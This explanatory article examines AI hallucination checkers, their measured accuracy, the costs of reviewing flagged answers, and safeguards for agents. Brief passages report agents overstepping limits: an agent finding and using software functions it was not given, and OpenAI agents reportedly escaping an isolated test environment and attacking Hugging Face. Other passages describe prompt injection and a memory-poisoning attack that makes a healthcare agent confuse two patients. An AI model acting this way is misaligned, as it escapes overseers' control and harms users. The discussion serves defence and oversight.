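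The ensemble scored 79.5 percent on all 29,320 claims in the benchmark's test set, which now has eleven datasets. That beat the two decision models on their own by 1.7 and 2.2 points. On the smaller sample, the ensemble was 0.4 points ahead of the frontier model, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. It used the frontier model for about four claims in five, so it saved little over using that model for everything. However, when the two decision models agreed with high confidence that a claim was supported, they were right 98.7 percent of the time.

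Splitting text up helped most with long summaries that contained a single wrong detail. On full-length news articles, one decision model caught 21 of 57 unsupported summaries when it judged each summary whole, and the ensemble caught 33. Hobbs and Hinson looked at 15 summaries that only the ensemble judged correctly, and eight of those judgments depended on reading one sentence at a time. A developer would get around the averaging problem in BARTScore and UniEval by checking each sentence separately. But Tang and his co-authors found that splitting sentences into separate facts made MiniCheck slightly worse.

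Any checker's performance depends heavily on the text it checks. The ensemble scored 91 percent on a dataset of reasoning steps but 60 percent on answers to experts' questions, where the other leading systems also scored about 60 percent.

Some of the apparent errors are mistakes by the people who labelled the data. For *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), reviewers rechecked cases where a GPT or Gemini judge disagreed with the original label. In one dataset of news summaries, they decided that 83 percent of the disputed summaries did contain a hallucination. With the corrected labels, Gemini's accuracy rose by 8.5 points to 96.2 percent and GPT's by 4.3 points to 90.2 percent. Reviewing only the disputes favours the judges, because it misses cases where a judge and the original labeller made the same mistake.

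Checkers' errors also affect published hallucination rates. Vectara uses HHEM to rank language models by how faithfully they summarise a document. Hobbs and Hinson cite its October 2026 table, in which the latest models from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Google, have hallucination rates between 6.5 and 19.2 percent. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6 percent. Because HHEM misses some errors and flags some good sentences, small differences between models mean little.

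### What Prediction Guard has published

Prediction Guard's documentation gives no accuracy figure for its check, on LLM-AggreFact or any other test. It describes the models behind the check as "State Of The Art" without naming them. The two California answers show that the score separates a near-copy from a direct contradiction, which is an easy case. An answer that gave the population as 39.8 million instead of 38.9 million would have been a better test.

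A Prediction Guard reference page, also titled *Factuality*, explains that the scores are really "factual consistency scores". But the company's *Data Extraction + Factuality* describes the checks as "ensuring the reliability of output" in a worked example about conversations between doctors and patients. No checker with published results is accurate enough to justify that description. Even GPT-6 Astra missed about one in seven unsupported claims. To find out how many Prediction Guard's check misses, customers will have to label some of their own documents and count.

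## When is a checked answer good enough for a business to use?

A company that has counted the errors its check misses still has to decide whether to accept them. Whitenack assumes some will always remain. On Intel's podcast, he compared language models to college-level interns, who do useful work if somebody explains the task clearly and gives them the right data. Nobody expects interns to get everything right, and one who doesn't know the company's policies may mishandle its data. He said models have similar weaknesses and that these "will never go away". The best a company can do is detect when something has gone wrong and have a response ready.

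Comparing a model to an intern sets sensible expectations but understates the need for an automatic check. An intern usually stops making a mistake once a manager points it out, whereas a model keeps making it until somebody changes the prompt, the documents or the model. A model can also answer thousands of customers before anyone notices a pattern, while an intern might answer twenty a day.

### Choosing the response in advance

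Whitenack recommends planning around the application rather than the model. He credits this approach to Donato Capitella of the security firm WithSecure. It starts by asking who will use the application and how that use could go wrong. A hospital's internal search tool and a shop's public chatbot may need different precautions even if they run on the same model.

When an answer fails its check, a help desk could show the customer the relevant page of the manual or pass the question to an employee. It could also have the model try again, but each new attempt gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. Suppose a model invents an answer to a certain question every time, and the check has an 80 percent chance of catching each invention. If the attempts are independent, there is a 59 percent chance that at least one of four invented answers will pass.

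Whitenack wants the company to make these choices itself. On the podcast he said providers of closed models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, may filter or change the models' inputs and outputs. This protects users from some harms, but it can mean that "you get moderated and you don't know why". A company that runs an open model has to add its own guardrails, but can then see and adjust them.

In the 2024 talk, Whitenack gave the example of Prediction Guard's detector for prompt injection (planting instructions in a prompt to hijack the model). Developers can use the detector separately from the chat application. If it blocks a harmless message, they can send that message directly to the detector, look at the score and change the threshold.

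Likewise, if most of the good answers that a company blocks have consistency scores just under its threshold, the threshold is probably too strict. But Prediction Guard hasn't disclosed its checking models, so a customer can see that an answer scored 0.45 but can't find out why.

### Medics, consultants and lawyers

Whitenack's high-stakes example is a customer's application that assists field medics in disaster relief and military settings. He asked his audience to imagine a medic with 16 casualties. Wrong advice could injure or kill someone, and the medic has little time to check it. Having a person review doubtful answers, the obvious safeguard in an office, may be useless here. The application might do better to withhold a doubtful answer and show the relevant page of the medical manual.

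He added that a confident wrong answer can create legal liability even where nobody's health is at risk. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Deloitte's Australian firm would refund the Australian government part of its fee of about A$440,000 over errors of this kind in a report. The report cited nonexistent academic papers and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a language model.

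A factual-consistency check could have caught the quotation if somebody had supplied the judgment as source text. That check would not have worked for the missing papers, because there was no text to compare them with, but looking up each reference in a library catalogue would have exposed them.

Lawyers keep relying on hallucinated AI output. In spring 2026, the software developer Simon Willison noted in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast* that a database of legal cases involving AI hallucinations had reached 1,228 entries.

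### What a passing score leaves open

Even a perfect consistency check would pass an answer that accurately repeats a false or outdated source. For example, a chatbot that correctly quotes last year's price list would get a perfect score while misleading customers about current prices.

Omissions are harder to spot. Suppose one paragraph of a medical manual gives the dose of a painkiller, and another warns against using it on patients with head injuries. An answer that gives only the dose agrees with the manual but could do serious harm. The check would not catch the omission if the software had retrieved only the paragraph with the dose.

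Source text can also become corrupted while an application is running. In a June 2026 episode of Practical AI, Whitenack described a healthcare agent that stores information from earlier messages. If someone tells it over several messages to treat patient A as patient B, a request about one patient eventually brings up information about the other. He presented this as a security problem, but the wrong answer would also pass a consistency check because it would match the agent's stored notes.

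Some answers have no source text. If a manager asks whether to open a second shop, a check can compare the rent and sales figures in the reply with the company's records, but no document can show whether the advice is good.

### How strict should the threshold be?

Suppose an application gives 1,000 answers, and 50 of them are unsupported by their source text. The check catches 80 percent of those 50 and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 950.

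| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Supported answers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Checking lowers the share of unsupported answers from 5 percent of all answers to about 1.2 percent of those that pass. But someone has to review 135 flagged answers, of which only 40 are real errors. Reviewers who find nothing wrong with seven answers out of ten may stop reading carefully.

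A real check could easily raise more false alarms. The frontier model that Hobbs and Hinson tested caught about 80 percent of unsupported claims, but its balanced accuracy implies that it also flagged about 20 percent of the supported ones. At that rate, the company in the example would get 190 false alarms instead of 95.

Whether the review is worth paying for depends on how much an error costs. Suppose a review costs $5 and, optimistically, the reviewer always recognises an error. The company could also choose a stricter threshold, at which the check catches 47 of the 50 unsupported answers but wrongly flags 30 percent of the others.

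| Policy | Answers reviewed | Errors that get through | Review cost per additional error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 50 | – |
| Review answers flagged at the original threshold | 135 | 10 | $17 |
| Review answers flagged at the stricter threshold | 332 | 3 | $141 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | $1,113 |

The last column compares each policy with the one above it. For instance, moving to the stricter threshold adds 197 reviews and prevents seven more errors, which costs $141 per additional error prevented.

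If a wrong answer about opening hours costs a shop $10 in lost goodwill, the shop should not review those answers. The original threshold is justified when a wrong delivery promise costs $100, and the stricter one when a billing error costs $500. Once an error costs more than about $1,100, a person should read every answer, and the check is useful mainly for showing that person where to look first.

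The same reasoning gives a rule for a single answer. A person should review it if

probability that it is wrong × cost of the error > cost of the review

If a review costs $5 and an error costs $500, it is worth reviewing any answer with more than a 1 percent chance of being wrong. But a developer can't simply set the threshold at 0.99, because a score may not be a reliable probability. Do Rosario and Atef found that 29 percent of the claims Jev rated about 5 percent likely to be supported were in fact supported. The company has to label a sample of its own answers and see how often those with a given score are wrong.

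### Are hallucinations now too rare to worry about?

These costs change as models improve. Suppose the number of unsupported answers in the example drops from 50 to 10 in 1,000. The same check would then flag 107 answers, but only eight would be real errors, and each error prevented would cost $67 in reviews instead of $17. A better model therefore makes the check harder to justify for errors that cost little, even though the check is no less accurate, but it would still be worth using for a $500 error.

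Measured rates vary too much to show how close models are to that level. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 3 Responsible AI* (2026) gives hallucination rates from 22 to 94 percent for 26 leading models on one new benchmark. Those rates are probably higher than a business would see, because benchmark designers look for questions that models get wrong, and customers mostly ask easier ones. But even the strong open models in Roig's tests sometimes invented an answer when the documents did not contain one.

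Hallucinations are probably easiest to tolerate in programming. Developers used to have to run and test whatever code ChatGPT wrote, but Willison points out that coding agents now do this themselves. If an agent uses a function that doesn't exist, the program fails and the agent can try something else. A legal brief that cites an imaginary case produces no such error. Willison calls it an open question how many kinds of office work besides programming suit this cycle of testing and retrying.

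The 1,228 legal cases can't be used to calculate a hallucination rate either, because nobody knows how many documents lawyers wrote with AI over the same period. But they show that a rare error can be expensive when people stop looking for it.

In 2026 Whitenack expressed more confidence in the technology but still explained how it works in the same way. In January, he said on Practical AI (2026) that reasoning models "just produce text", but he also called agents transformative when people with relevant expertise direct them. By August he had a more flattering comparison than the intern. He said on Practical AI that a worker could now be like the head of a Formula One team, setting the strategy while each agent in the crew does one job very well.

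### When the output is an action

An agent can do damage without stating anything false. If it deletes the wrong folder, there is no sentence to compare with a source. A developer could check the agent's explanation, but the folder may already be gone.

In the 2024 talk, Whitenack recommended two precautions, using the example of a desktop assistant asked to switch three applications to dark mode. If the assistant has administrator rights, a mistake could change far more than the colour settings, so it should have only the permissions the task requires. It should also produce a dry run, a list of the changes it would make, for a person to approve or edit.

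He said this had worked well for customers who configure computer networks. Writing the first version of a configuration is tedious, and a skilled engineer can correct a draft much faster than they can write one from scratch. This helps only if the person checking the draft can read a network configuration well enough to judge it.

Developers also have to block an agent's access to any function it shouldn't use, because leaving a function out of the instructions does not stop the agent from using it. In June 2026 on Practical AI, Whitenack gave the example of a developer who tells an agent about two functions of a company's software but leaves the others switched on. The agent can read the software's documentation, find the other functions and use them. Even a technical barrier can fail. The following month, Whitenack and Benson devoted an episode to OpenAI agents that had escaped an isolated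 test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Human approval gets harder as agents work faster and more independently. In August, on Practical AI, Whitenack described a manufacturer whose agents could respond to a problem with a supplier. One would process the supplier's notice, another would look for a replacement, and the system would then prepare orders or drafts. A purchasing manager could reasonably approve a draft order before it goes out. There may be no time for approval in a cyberattack. Whitenack said in June that people would still have to make decisions about containing threats, but that a company can't wait to wake its head of security if an attack takes seconds.

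He left that conflict unresolved. One way to reduce it is to sort actions by how easily somebody can reverse them. A security agent might disconnect a laptop at three in the morning without asking, because an employee can reconnect it later, but it should wait for approval before wiping the laptop. Benson pointed out that reversing an agent's work can be difficult when the agent runs something critical, because the work has to continue while people repair the damage.

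By mid-2026, Whitenack no longer treated checks on inputs and outputs as the main safeguard for agents. He called them "table stakes", a minimum that every company needs, but also "maybe overemphasized". He compared them to taking your temperature, which is sensible but doesn't replace a doctor and a healthy diet. He was discussing a security framework from Anthropic that also covers agents' identities, permissions, activity records, and recovery after a failure. In his opinion, more than 90 percent of businesses using AI fall short of that framework, but he cited no survey.

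The change of emphasis suits Whitenack's business, Prediction Guard, which now sells software for restricting and monitoring agents that it calls an AI control plane. He advertised it in the middle of that episode. Anthropic, which sells agents, also has an interest in persuading companies that they can use them safely. The argument is still sound, because a company can't learn from a consistency score whether an agent should have had access to the payroll.

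He said a company's records should show which person started the agent, what goal it had, which prompts it issued, which tools it used with what input, and which rule blocked an action. In another June episode of Practical AI, he predicted that auditors would start asking for this kind of evidence as companies move beyond asking customers to trust them. In a dispute over liability, a company could also use such records to show what score a wrong answer received, what the threshold was and who approved it.
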